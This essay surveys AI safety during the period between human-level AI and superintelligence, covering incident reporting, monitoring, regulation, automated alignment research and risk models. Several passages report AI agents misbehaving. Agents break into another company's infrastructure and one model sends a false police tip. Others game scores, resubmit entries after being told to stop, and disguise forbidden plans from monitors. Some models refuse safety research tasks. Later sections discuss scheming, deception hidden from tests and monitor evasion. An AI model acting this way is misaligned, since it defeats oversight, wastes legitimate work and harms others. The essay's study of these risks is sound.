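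Other failures took just as long to notice. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic model that sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police during testing in July. Anthropic detected the false tip in late September and told the police in early October. But one public failure can help people notice others. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that after the Hugging Face incident, developers quickly found similar incidents at other firms that nobody had discovered or disclosed before.

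Noticing is also the step that automation can shorten most. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitoring system that aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of flagging worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The system adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the models it monitors.

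This could cut the time to notice a failure from ten weeks to about an hour, if the monitors recognise the behaviour. OpenAI believes its current monitors would have raised the alarm more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. However, it had improved its monitoring using lessons from the incident, so this is weak evidence of how well the monitors would catch a new kind of failure.

### Turning a lesson into a rule

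The response in the months after the disclosure was stronger than Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* suggested, though little of it was binding. Days after the disclosure, the article had complained that few people seemed ready to acknowledge what the incident implied.

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold. It also delayed its Astra model because of the model's hacking ability. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) describes this as possibly the first such commitment by a leading developer. Astra came out the following month. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the pause a positive sign and a possible guide for the future, but Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) says there is no assurance that developers will give themselves enough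 time. Companies can also weaken or drop voluntary commitments. In February 2026, Anthropic weakened its promise to pause training if its models' capabilities outgrew its ability to control them.

Legislators were quick to propose laws. Within two days of OpenAI's disclosure, House members unveiled a bill to let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). A second bill, on security standards for AI agents, followed in early September (Sabin, 2026, *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents*). A week later, senators were still negotiating a broader safety bill (LaCasse, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*).

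In October, the White House told developers to disclose incidents immediately, and three federal agencies published voluntary practices for handling them. In November, California's government recommended mandatory safety standards, independent testing and emergency shutdown powers (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026), but these were still recommendations four months after the incident.

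In July 2025, only China and the EU required incident reporting for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). A year later, California, New York and Illinois had also passed reporting laws. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) explains that from January 2027, developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident to New York.

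But Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, argue that the three state laws may not have covered the Hugging Face incident at all. The laws list four kinds of reportable incident, and three of them require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and demonstrates a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Nobody can tell whether an incident meets these conditions without the information a report is supposed to provide. Arnold and Llerena would require reports of unexpected behaviour and failed safeguards before anyone gets hurt.

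The October guidance partly did this. As Hoefer explains, it covers significant actions that an AI agent takes without instructions and that compromise its operator's controls, even if no one outside the company is affected. It also covers near-misses. About three months after the incident exposed the gap, lawmakers have a better definition to copy, but developers don't have to follow the guidance. The EU's law covered the incident, and OpenAI reported it to European regulators, but Bastians and Herbosch (2026) warn in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the law may not cover future incidents.

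*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes an evidence dilemma for lawmakers. If they act too early, they may lock in rules that don't work, and if they wait, they may leave people exposed to serious risks. California's law is meant to ease the dilemma by producing evidence for later laws. That approach makes sense if the interval is long. If it is short, the first version of a law may be the only one in force before superintelligence arrives.

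Developers may also hesitate to be candid, because a detailed report could help someone sue or prosecute them. New York exempts its reports from public records law, which may encourage honesty but makes it harder for other developers and outside researchers to learn from the same failure.

### Alignment as an ordinary industrial problem

Companies have reason to fix faults that hurt their business even when no law requires it. In *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect on what it means to work*, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris (2022) argues that in a slow takeoff, many alignment problems first appear in systems too weak to cause a catastrophe, and large numbers of engineers work on them because they want their products to work as intended. In a fast takeoff, he argues, the danger never looks much more obvious than it did in 2022, so people already worried about catastrophe have to do most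 of the alignment research.

Shlegeris came to think companies would try the simple versions of several alignment methods by default. For example, people who are used to asking AI systems questions will naturally ask them to help evaluate a new system. He was less sure companies would push such methods to their limits, so he thought people worried about catastrophe should identify the parts of the problem that industry would neglect and concentrate on those.

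OpenAI's response to the July incident fits this pattern. After a failure that embarrassed it and harmed another company, it moved staff to security and alignment and accepted expensive delays. Industry is likely to neglect faults that don't hurt developers until it is too late. A coding assistant that cheats on its tests annoys customers, so its developer has a reason to fix it. However long the interval lasts, a developer has no such reason to fix an assistant that behaves perfectly until it has a real chance to seize power.

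### Using each generation to secure the next

*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* sets out a more hopeful argument about what can happen in a long interval. It is an attempt to reconstruct OpenAI's reasoning by two outsiders who don't fully accept it. On this view, developers use each generation of AI to help make the next one safe, so GPT-5 might help to align GPT-6. If each new model is only slightly more capable than the last, the helper can be a system that people already have good reason to trust. The argument assumes that checking alignment research is much easier than doing it. (How much such research AI could do is a separate question.)

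Suppose it takes 12 generations of models to reach superintelligence, each has a 5% chance of introducing a serious fault, and nobody ever corrects such a fault. The chance of getting through all 12 without one is 0.95^12, or about 54%. If developers take 24 smaller steps instead, the chance rises to about 62% if the risk per step falls to 2%, but drops to 48% if the risk falls only to 3%. Doubling the number of steps therefore helps only if it cuts the risk of each step by at least about half. With more time, people who discover a fault may also be able to go back to an earlier model and try again.

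The post's more controversial claim is that developers might be right to reach human-level AI sooner if doing so slows the takeoff that follows. An earlier start might slow takeoff for two main reasons. A small number of fairly cautious companies may find it easier to coordinate now than a larger group would later. Waiting could also create a compute overhang, a stock of unused computing power that developers could suddenly apply to AI. The post also argues that a month during takeoff is worth more than a month before it, because researchers can study very powerful systems and governments tend to respond to problems they can see.

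One commenter guesses that if developers paused, they would gain six months now but lose three months later, during takeoff. Hurrying would do the reverse, which is worthwhile if a month during takeoff is worth more than two months before it. Another commenter thinks the ratio for alignment research is ten to one. But a third objects that companies can't simply choose a slow takeoff, because its speed depends mostly on the technology. If so, developers who hurry would lose the six months and might gain nothing. The feedback loop in AI research strengthens this objection, since reaching human-level AI sooner does not by itself weaken the loop.

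### Whether lessons carry over to superintelligence

Reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score without doing what its developers wanted, is one of the oldest known problems in the field. OpenAI cites a boat-racing program from a decade ago that kept collecting the same targets instead of finishing the race. Researchers have since found and patched many such tricks, but more capable models have come up with more complex ones. After ten years of experience, people know what to look for but still have no lasting fix.

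Some fixes also leave the fault in place. After the July incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model would break into its infrastructure. The break-in rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the standing instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT product. That improvement comes from the model's surroundings, so the high rate can return when they change. The agents in the July incident had been running without those protections.

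Training might hide a fault in a similar way. Suppose a model sometimes deceives its overseers, and retraining has a 70% chance of removing the fault, a 20% chance of teaching the model to deceive only when nobody can catch it, and a 10% chance of changing nothing. If the developer retrains until the model passes its tests, the chance that the fault remains is 20/90, or about 22%, and repeating the same tests won't reduce it. These probabilities are invented, but the problem arises whenever a test can't distinguish an honest model from a careful deceiver. A longer interval helps if researchers use it to develop a different kind of test, or if the fault appears in ordinary use.

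Superintelligence makes this harder because people may no longer be able to check its work. Investigators learned a great deal about the July incident from the agents' written reasoning, in which some agents openly discussed whether they were breaking the rules. A far more capable system might not leave such a readable record. Chan and colleagues report that recent generations of AI are already harder to oversee, and that no one yet knows how to use AI reliably to oversee other AI. They also warn that people could lose the expertise to find and fix faults as they do less AI research themselves. After several years of relying on AI to do the research, people might therefore be less able to understand a new failure, even with more records of past ones.

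Lessons about organisations will probably carry over to later systems better than lessons about particular models. Clear rules about who can stop a test, and what staff must report to whom, are useful however the AI works, as long as people can still stop it. Developers could measure how well technical lessons carry over by taking a fix that worked on one model, applying it unchanged to models one, two and three generations newer, and recording when it fails. This would show how quickly fixes stop working on systems people can still check, but it couldn't prove that any fix would work on systems too advanced for people to check.

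### A long interval can still contain jumps

How much people can learn that will still apply to the next system depends on both the length of the interval and how different that system is from the last. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* treats speed and continuity separately for this reason. Even in a fairly fast takeoff, continuous progress makes it more likely that the safety methods for one model will work on the next.

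Suppose superintelligence is 12 units of capability beyond early transformative AI, and safety methods developed on one model work only on models up to two units more capable. If a developer releases 12 models over three years, each one unit better than the last, its methods carry over to every new model and it has three months to study each one. If the first 11 models together gain only four units and the last gains eight, the interval is still three years, but the methods fail on the last model. If the developer instead releases 12 evenly spaced models in one year, the methods carry over, but it has only a month to study each model, less than half the time OpenAI took to recognise what its agents were doing in 2026.

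Jumps could come from a new training method, a sudden increase in computing power, or the end of a pause during which unused computing power piled up. The rapid fall in OpenAI's pretraining losses in 2026 may be a mild example, if it happened because the company was clearing a backlog.

Progress that is gradual inside a company can also look sudden to everyone else. Arnold and Llerena expect the gap between the models that developers use internally and those they release to grow, particularly as developers use AI to speed up their research. OpenAI had never intended to release the model mainly responsible for the July incident. If a company trains a new model every month but releases only one a year, its staff see 12 small steps each year while regulators and outside researchers see one large one. Over a three-year interval, the outsiders could get only three chances to learn.

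## What AI systems can add to alignment research before superintelligence

Much of alignment research is AI research, so a developer could assign thousands of copies of an early transformative AI to work on making the next systems safe while other copies worked on making them more capable. How much of the safety work would be usable depends on how long developers have systems that are capable enough to help and safe enough to use.

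### Two feedback loops

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who now works at Anthropic, describes two feedback loops in *AI for AI safety* (2025). In the first, AI speeds up AI research. In the second, people use AI they can control to get better at handling the next, more capable AI, which they can then use safely too. The second loop has to keep ahead of the first or hold it back. Carlsmith includes more than alignment research in the second loop. For example, AI could help secure computers against rogue systems, forecast risks, or design ways for countries to verify that others are keeping an agreement to slow down.

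He calls the best time for this work the "sweet spot", the range of capability in which AI systems could radically improve safety but could not disempower humanity, given the precautions people have taken. He calls the range above it the "spicy zone", where AI could take over and people are relying on it to choose not to. Better monitoring and security would raise the level of capability at which the sweet spot ends.

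The length of the interval therefore matters largely because it affects how long developers spend in this range. If the range covers a year of progress at the ordinary pace and progress becomes ten times as fast, developers pass through it in about five weeks. A three-month pause inside the range would give them more than four months in total with systems that can help, while the same pause a year earlier would add three months of mostly human research. Carlsmith thinks this is a reason to wait until the useful range to slow down, if developers can only slow down for a limited total time. He isn't sure that time is limited, because early slowdowns could give people practice and make later ones easier. He also thinks people are right to distrust developers who race toward dangerous capabilities and promise to slow down at the last moment.

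There may be no range of capability in which AI can do useful alignment research but can't take over. Good alignment research involves thinking about computer security, human psychology and how an AI might evade control, so a system that is good at it might also be good at taking over. In the comments on the essay, John Wentworth objects that Carlsmith treats capability as a single scale and sorts the arguments people make about AI rather than the properties future AI will have. The first objection matters in practice because, if abilities develop unevenly, a system could become excellent at breaking into computers before it could do useful alignment research. Developers would then never get a safe period in which to use it.

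Other critics think AI will be unhelpful or unsafe for alignment research until humans have made radical progress on alignment themselves. According to Carlsmith, the leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thought in 2024 that humans would first have to enhance their own intelligence. He replies in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) that developers need only what he calls an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), a system they can safely use to do all the intellectual work of alignment research at least as well as top human experts. Building one can't be harder than building an aligned superintelligence, because an aligned superintelligence would be an alignment MVP too.

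That argument is sound, but it shows only that the first task is no harder than the second, and both could be too hard for the time available. Carlsmith himself considers it extremely dangerous to do this research frantically during an intelligence explosion. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), he adds that the amount of time matters even if AI does most or all of the alignment work.

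### Experiments with automated alignment researchers

AI systems have recently become much better at research. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), the best agent in early 2025 scored 21% on a test of reproducing machine-learning papers from scratch. About a year later, AI beat human researchers on an open alignment problem. Chan and colleagues cite this result as evidence that AI sometimes outperforms experts.

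The original experiment is from *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026). The problem was how people could train an AI smarter than they are. A small language model stood in for the human and a larger one for the smarter AI. The small model labeled examples, with many mistakes, and the larger model learned from those labels. A training method scored 0 if the larger model did no better than the small one, and 1 if it did as well as it would have with correct labels. For example, if the small model is right 60% of the time and the larger model could reach 80% with correct labels, a method that gets the larger model to 70% scores 0.5.

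Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. In the example, a student is right about 65% of the time at 0.23 and about 79% of the time at 0.97.

The comparison somewhat favors the agents, because they could invent new methods while the humans were tuning old ones. The agents could also submit answers to the test as often as they liked, so some of their gains may have come from fitting that test. Wen and colleagues tried two of the agents' methods on new kinds of data. The best one worked on both mathematics and coding, but the other failed on coding. They also tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems. It gained half a point, which could have been noise. They suspect they didn't adapt the method well enough.

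The agents cheated too, in ways none of the researchers had predicted. On coding problems, some agents ran the programs to see which worked, so the small model's labels became irrelevant. Others worked out the correct test answers by changing one answer at a time and watching the score. When the researchers blocked these tricks, the agents found new ones.

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 work on ten known faults in small models, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). For each fault, five agents spent up to 48 hours proposing training methods, trying each for about half an hour and comparing scores. The leading method reduced the fault in all ten cases, even on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

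For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers proposed 30 methods for seven of the faults. The agents beat the best human proposal on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. They cost about $4 an hour each, against $150 for a human. But the humans could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The winning methods may also have made the models less useful. Instruction-following scores fell in all ten cases, by around 10 to 12 points in five, and the check for lost ability was too imprecise to reject drops of that size. The study also appeared under the more modest title *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*.

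A smaller trial in the same study comes closest to what developers would need during the interval. Claude Sonnet 5 had to align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet 5 had raised the early version's score in an automated audit to 65%. The released Opus 4.8, which received Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. This is impressive, but the early version had already received some alignment-related training, and the two models are only two points apart on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Chen and colleagues also didn't test whether the improvements would survive the extensive further training on other tasks that a developer would probably want to do.

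Both studies gave the agents a numerical score to improve, and agents have done worse without one. In two case studies, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) found that agents could do the engineering but could not produce papers good enough for a top conference. Experts found the agents' first hypotheses interesting, but the agents struggled to find a new approach when experiments disproved them. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) found that humans were still pivotal in creating benchmarks, especially in coming up with ideas.

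Chen and colleagues, by contrast, found that agents did no better when they started from a human's idea. The findings are consistent if agents no longer need help to raise a score but still need people to decide which scores are worth raising. Models also showed weak research judgement in Epoch's November trial, which supports this explanation.

### Why alignment results are harder to check

Capability researchers can train a model, measure it and adjust the training, but alignment researchers cannot safely give a system the chance to do something catastrophic to find out whether it would. They have to study substitutes, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models, and then judge how much the results reveal about the real system. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (2026), identifies the lack of a direct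 test as a central difficulty for automated alignment research and argues that human judgement on such questions is systematically flawed.

AI agents could produce convincing but wrong safety research without meaning any harm. If developers train them on human approval, the training removes only the mistakes that people notice. Agents may also make mistakes that no human would make, so reviewers won't think to look for them. For example, an agent might save a test for secret scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested.

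Combining many results can also create false confidence if they share an assumption. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that its next model is secretly scheming, and ten papers each halve the odds. If the papers are independent, the chance falls to about 0.1%. But suppose they all rely on the same theory of how models behave, which has a 10% chance of being wrong, and the papers are worthless if it is. The chance of scheming is then about 5%, roughly 50 times as high, even though no single paper contains a mistake. AI researchers with the same training are especially likely to share such assumptions. A developer that wrongly concludes that a superintelligence is safe may not get a chance to correct its error, as other sciences usually do over time.

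Arcadia Impact, an organisation that runs automated alignment experiments, has found that even small ones are hard to check. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* (2026) describes runs in which four to six agents worked for about 16 hours and submitted a couple of hundred findings. In one run, a researcher who knew the task well reported that everything had gone well, but had missed an agent that submitted more than ten nearly identical entries in the hope of a lucky score. In another, agents had to gather evidence for a blog post that an AI judge would grade. They repeatedly resubmitted the same text because the judge's scores varied, and continued after the researchers told them to try something else.

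The agents' reports also became harder to understand as the runs went on. One report's title included the phrase "meta-alone non-contrastive mb-meta-s0". In the most successful run, the agents reached the maximum score almost immediately. Because they could not improve their score further, they designed harder tests for themselves and produced a useful result.

Wen and colleagues, however, spent far less time understanding and checking the agents' ideas than they would have needed to come up with them, although they expect this to change as the ideas become stranger. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about alignment research that people can test with experiments, because people have a good record of judging such work in other sciences. He worries more about conceptual research, such as developing threat models or arguing that a system is safe, where people can often do little except think and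 argue. He hopes AI will first do a huge amount of experimental work, including work on better ways to check conceptual research.

One proposed method for this step is to break a hard question into easier ones that people can judge, for example by having two AI systems debate it. Bowkis and colleagues reply that existing methods of this kind don't handle evidence with shared weaknesses, as in the ten-paper example. No experiment has yet settled whether this step can succeed. Until one does, developers have good reason to treat the types of work separately, as Cotton-Barratt (2026) suggests in *Three types of automated alignment work*. A subtly misaligned AI might do little harm by running experiments for people to check, but a great deal by deciding what a safe system should look like or by training its own successor.

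### Deliberately poor work

All this would be worse if the AIs doing the research were trying to deceive people. Carlsmith fears that a power-seeking AI would sabotage safety work while doing capability work properly. The developer would then see rapid progress on capabilities and might conclude that its AIs were reliable.

Direct tests have so far found little sign that AI models sabotage safety research. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four leading models would do so while working as coding assistants inside an AI company. It found no confirmed sabotage, but two Claude models often refused to do safety-related research tasks, which wastes time. Poor work that looks like an honest failure is much harder to recognise than a refusal, so the absence of confirmed sabotage is only moderately reassuring, especially for more capable models.

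AI monitors can catch some misconduct. Chen and colleagues' monitor flagged cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of the 39 involved rerunning the same method in the hope of a better score, but in eight cases the agent tried to disguise a forbidden plan. The true number could be higher, since the monitor may have missed some cases. Chen and colleagues also note that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection. *Aligning Autoresearch* found that current agents are not good enough at locating such hacks in research.

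Carlsmith thinks developers could, as a last resort, use even scheming AI for work that people can check very thoroughly. He would want them to use the results to rule out scheming in later systems as soon as possible. Much less of the work would be usable than if the AI weren't scheming.

### How much the extra labour is worth

Suppose a developer has a million AI researchers working at human speed, as in the earlier example, and assigns 10% or 50% of them to safety. Each project takes one researcher-year. The developer also employs 200 people who can each check one project a week. If s is the share of the N AI researchers working on safety, T is the length of the interval in years, and R reviewers each check c projects a year, the number of projects that are both finished and checked is the smaller of

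sNT and RcT

| Share of AI labour on safety | Length of interval | Projects finished | Projects checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 months | 25,000 | 2,600 |
| 50% | 3 months | 125,000 | 2,600 |
| 10% | 24 months | 200,000 | 20,800 |
| 50% | 24 months | 1,000,000 | 20,800 |

Where human checking is the bottleneck, lengthening the interval adds much more to checked safety work than assigning more AI researchers to safety. Raising the share of AI researchers working on safety from 10% to 50% produces five times as much finished work but no more checked work, because 1% of them would already keep the human reviewers almost fully occupied. Lengthening the interval from three months to 24 produces eight times as much checked work at either share.

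This bottleneck limits capability research less, because benchmarks can check much of the work automatically. In the three-month case with an even split, the developer might be able to use most of its 125,000 capability projects but only 2,600 of its safety projects.

The example is too pessimistic in some ways. With more projects to choose from, people could check the most promising ones, provided they trusted the method used to pick them. AI could also help with the checking. If it reliably did 90% of each review, the same 200 people could review 26,000 projects in three months, enough to cover everything that 10% of the AI researchers produced. But AI reviews may not be that reliable, because an AI reviewer may share the AI researchers' blind spots. The example also probably overstates how many projects the AI researchers would finish. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites evidence that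 teams of agents did worse than their best member and explored a narrower range of questions than people do.

Some alignment work would also take a long time no matter how many researchers did it. Chen and colleagues' agents could try about 150 methods for each fault because a training run took half an hour. If a fault showed up only after the model had worked for a week, a three-month interval would allow 13 rounds of trying a method and learning from the result, and a two-year interval would allow 104. Chen and colleagues worry that this delay will make alignment improve more slowly than capability.

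Developers also have to choose to devote computing power to safety. The experiments so far were cheap because they mostly used small models. Testing whether a method works on a frontier model may need the same chips that capability researchers want, and a developer in a close race will be reluctant to give them up. Carlsmith lists inadequate investment among his main practical worries. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could help with tax incentives, prizes, grants of computing power and advance commitments to buy the results.

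These measures would do the most good if they also funded reviewers and better ways to check research. A developer can start another hundred thousand copies of an AI researcher whenever it has the chips, but training people to judge alignment research takes years. If the period between human-level AI and superintelligence may last only a few months, developers have to recruit and train most of the reviewers before it begins.

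## Why a longer interval can add risk

A longer interval gives people more time to check alignment research, but it also exposes them for longer to human-level AI that may be misaligned. Whether it reduces the overall risk depends on how much of the danger builds up over time and how much comes all at once when superintelligence arrives.

### State risk and step risk

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom called danger that builds up over time state risk, and danger from making a transition step risk. The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* gives the example of a large asteroid, which is a state risk because it is more likely to hit Earth by 2030 than by 2029, as that allows an extra year for an impact. A hiker who has to jump across a ravine faces a step risk. Standing at the edge doesn't make the jump more dangerous, but waiting helps only if she uses the time to practise or build a bridge.

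Step risk alone is therefore no reason to hurry or to wait. According to the reading-group notes *Superintelligence 27*, Bostrom thought the state risks of the world before advanced AI were low compared with the step risk from AI. That view supports taking time before anyone builds human-level AI. It gives weaker support for a long interval afterward, because the world would then contain AI systems that might be misaligned, and the state risk could be much higher.

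### How speed can reduce risk

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that faster technological progress often lowers the total risk of catastrophe. They model technology in general, and in the simplest version the hazard δ depends only on the level of technology, A. If technology advances at speed v, the cumulative hazard is

X = ∫ (δ(A) / v) dA

and the chance that no catastrophe ever happens is e^(−X). Suppose a dangerous range of technology carries a hazard of 2% a year. A civilisation that takes ten years to cross it has an 18% chance of catastrophe on the way, and one that takes five years has a chance of just under 10%. If a civilisation stops partway and stays there, catastrophe is certain sooner or later.

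Trammell and Aschenbrenner then assume that people can give up some consumption to make the world safer. Richer people are willing to give up more, because extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose. The hazard may therefore rise at first and fall later, and faster growth makes the safer period arrive sooner.

They also consider danger from developing technology itself, with a hazard rate proportional to v^ζ, where v is the speed of development. Doubling the speed halves the time, so it multiplies the total risk by 2^(ζ−1). The risk stays the same if ζ is 1 and doubles if ζ is 2. If ζ is above 1, running dangerous experiments at the same time is riskier than running them one after another. Many arguments for a long interval imply that ζ is above 1 for AI, since developers who build models in quick succession learn less from each before starting the next.

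Faster technological progress can also add risk if safety measures don't speed up with it. In one of their examples, technology raises the hazard while policy reduces it by a factor of (1 + t)^2 after t years, however fast technology advances. If technology grows as (1 + t)^0.5, the cumulative hazard is 2, and the chance of survival is e^(−2), or about 14%. If it grows as (1 + t)^1.5, the cumulative hazard is infinite, and the chance of survival is zero. Laws and institutions that change at their own pace could fall behind AI in a similar way.

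Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that someone who only wants to minimise total risk should prefer faster AI development under three conditions:

- AI speeds up technology across the board.
- The hazard depends mainly on the level of technology, or rises not much more than in proportion to speed.
- Policymakers strike the best balance between consumption and safety.

They add that this doesn't settle how strictly to regulate the use of AI, or whether to slow particular fields. In the December 2025 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically positive and may easily be high. In a passage from the paper quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), they write that if risk rises more than in proportion to speed, the safest speed may have a limit, but some growth is still safer than none as long as any state risk exists.

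The condition about policymakers looks the least realistic. In 2019, a commenter on an early draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, objected that fear of being conquered can drive even rich countries to build dangerous technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accepted in their 2024 version that acceleration can raise risk if policy fails badly enough or if speed is itself dangerous. Their model shows that extra time adds risk, which people have to weigh against what they learn in that time. It doesn't show that a short interval is safer overall, because both exceptions seem plausible for AI.

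### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose the hazard is 0.5% a month throughout the interval. Superintelligence then brings a step risk, which would be 30% with no interval at all and halves with every year of preparation. Unlike the earlier example with the same monthly hazard, this one lets extra time make superintelligence safer. For an interval of T months, the total risk is

1 − 0.995^T × (1 − 0.3 × 0.5^(T/12))

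| Length of interval | Risk before superintelligence | Risk from superintelligence | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 3% | 21% | 24% |
| 12 months | 6% | 14% | 20% |
| 24 months | 11% | 7% | 18% |
| 36 months | 17% | 3% | 20% |
| 60 months | 26% | 1% | 27% |

Lengthening the interval from six months to 24 cuts total risk from 23.5% to 18%, but lengthening it to 60 months raises the risk to 26.7%. The risk is lowest at about 23 months and stays within about a percentage point of that minimum between 15 and 33 months. Most of the risk comes from superintelligence if the interval is shorter than about 19 months, and from the first stage if it is longer. At 60 months, the first stage accounts for 97% of the risk.

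*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) shows where such a minimum falls. Waiting reduces the total risk as long as the chance of getting through the step safely grows proportionally faster than the hazard lowers the chance of reaching it. Six months into the example, another month of preparation raises the chance of a safe step by about 1.5%, three times the monthly hazard of 0.5%. After 23 months, another month raises it by only 0.5%, just enough to offset the hazard.

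The answer changes a great deal with other assumptions:

| Assumption | Total risk, 6 months | Total risk, 24 months | Total risk, 60 months | Safest length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 24% | 18% | 27% | About 23 months |
| Hazard halves every year as people gain experience | 23% | 13% | 9% | The longer the better |
| Preparation stops helping after one year | 24% | 25% | 37% | 12 months |
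| Hazard doubles every two years | 24% | 22% | 56% | About 16 months |

The risk is nearly the same under all four assumptions for a six-month interval, but ranges from 9% to 56% for a five-year interval. The case for a very long interval therefore depends heavily on whether people can make the first stage safer as it goes on.

### How quickly preparation stops helping

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) expects the benefits of waiting to come early. He considers a pause between when developers could deploy advanced AI and when they do. He expects researchers to make very rapid progress for the first weeks or months, because they can finally study the real system, then fast progress for perhaps another year, moderate progress for several more years, and very little after that. In many of his scenarios, the best pause lasts months or a small number of years.

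His calculations also count the people who die of disease and old age while waiting for a superintelligence that could cure them, so his preferred pauses are shorter than if he only wanted to minimise the risk of catastrophe. But in the worked example, as in his calculations, the best wait is short when safety progress is very fast or very slow, because people either finish the useful work quickly or gain little by waiting. If the step risk halves every three months instead of every year, the safest interval falls from 23 months to about 11. If it halves only every five years, extra time no longer lowers the total risk.

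The 0.5% hazard in the worked example could be too low. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests, as an illustration, that regulators could limit each company to a 1% existential risk a month. Three companies at that limit would create a risk of about 3% a month. At any hazard above about 2.4%, lengthening the interval in the worked example is harmful from the start. The comparison is loose, because the 1% limit also covers the danger of training more capable systems, which is partly step risk. The AI Futures Project still expects slower development to help a lot. In its illustration, the chance of an irreversible AI takeover is 75% at full speed and about 40% with limits on risk.

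Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, used these judgements in a more detailed model. It covers an 18-month takeoff from AI that can do all of a company's coding to TED-AI, with both state and step risk. The value of an extra month, in cumulative hazard avoided, is

mA − w

Here m is roughly the proportion of later hazard that a month of safety research removes, A is the cumulative hazard still ahead, and w is the monthly hazard of waiting with the current model. At the start, m is about 0.086, A is about 1.39 and w is only 0.002, so an extra month removes about 50 times as much hazard as it adds. The benefit shrinks as takeoff proceeds, and from month 15.9 an extra month adds risk overall. By then, waiting with the current model is dangerous, and little later hazard remains for research to reduce.

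Gan assumes that the danger ends when takeoff does. If superintelligence remained dangerous afterwards, late safety research would be worth more. The results also depend on how much researchers learn and how long that knowledge stays useful. If everything they learn applies to later models, a 12-month pause at the start that shifts the freed computing power to safety research cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 15%. If half the knowledge becomes useless by the end of takeoff, the same pause cuts the chance only to about 31%. If safety research achieves nothing, limiting the computing power for AI research raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, and making developers use older models for their research raises it by 16.8 points.

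These figures come from invented scenarios and rough judgements, so we can't use them to decide how long the real interval should be. But they show that we should look at whether the hazard of living with human-level AI is falling and whether safety research is still making the next step safer.

### More copies in more roles

Experience should make each AI system safer, but the number of systems will probably grow. Gan assumes that a developer's computing power doubles every six months. If the number of copies grows at the same rate and each copy stays equally dangerous, a hazard of 0.5% a month becomes about 8% a month after two years. Developers would have to make each copy 16 times safer to keep the hazard at 0.5%.

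The systems would also take on more important work. In the first months, AI might mostly write software and run experiments inside AI companies. Two years later, it might also manage power grids, approve loans, plan military operations and advise ministers. A misaligned system would then have more ways to gain power, and people would find it harder to shut down. For example, a company can switch off a research assistant for a week while it investigates a warning sign, but a hospital can't do the same if it no longer has enough staff to work without AI.

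Bostrom worries that systems just short of full human-level AI could also make the world more dangerous by spreading the ability to make biological weapons, enabling swarms of autonomous drones, or raising the stakes between countries enough to start a major war. He thinks that if death rates change dramatically around this time, they are more likely to rise than fall, partly because new medicines take years to reach most people. Most of these dangers come from people misusing AI. But a government at war might also give AI systems authority it would never give them in peacetime, which would raise the risk from misalignment.

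### Copies that nobody can recall

Training produces a model's *weights*, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model. Some developers publish their weights, which lets others study and adapt the model, but most leading developers try to keep theirs secret.

Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, whose weights are published, had trailed the best closed models on its capabilities index by an average of only four months since January 2026. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was three months, and Stewart reports that the gap had widened slightly since October 2025.

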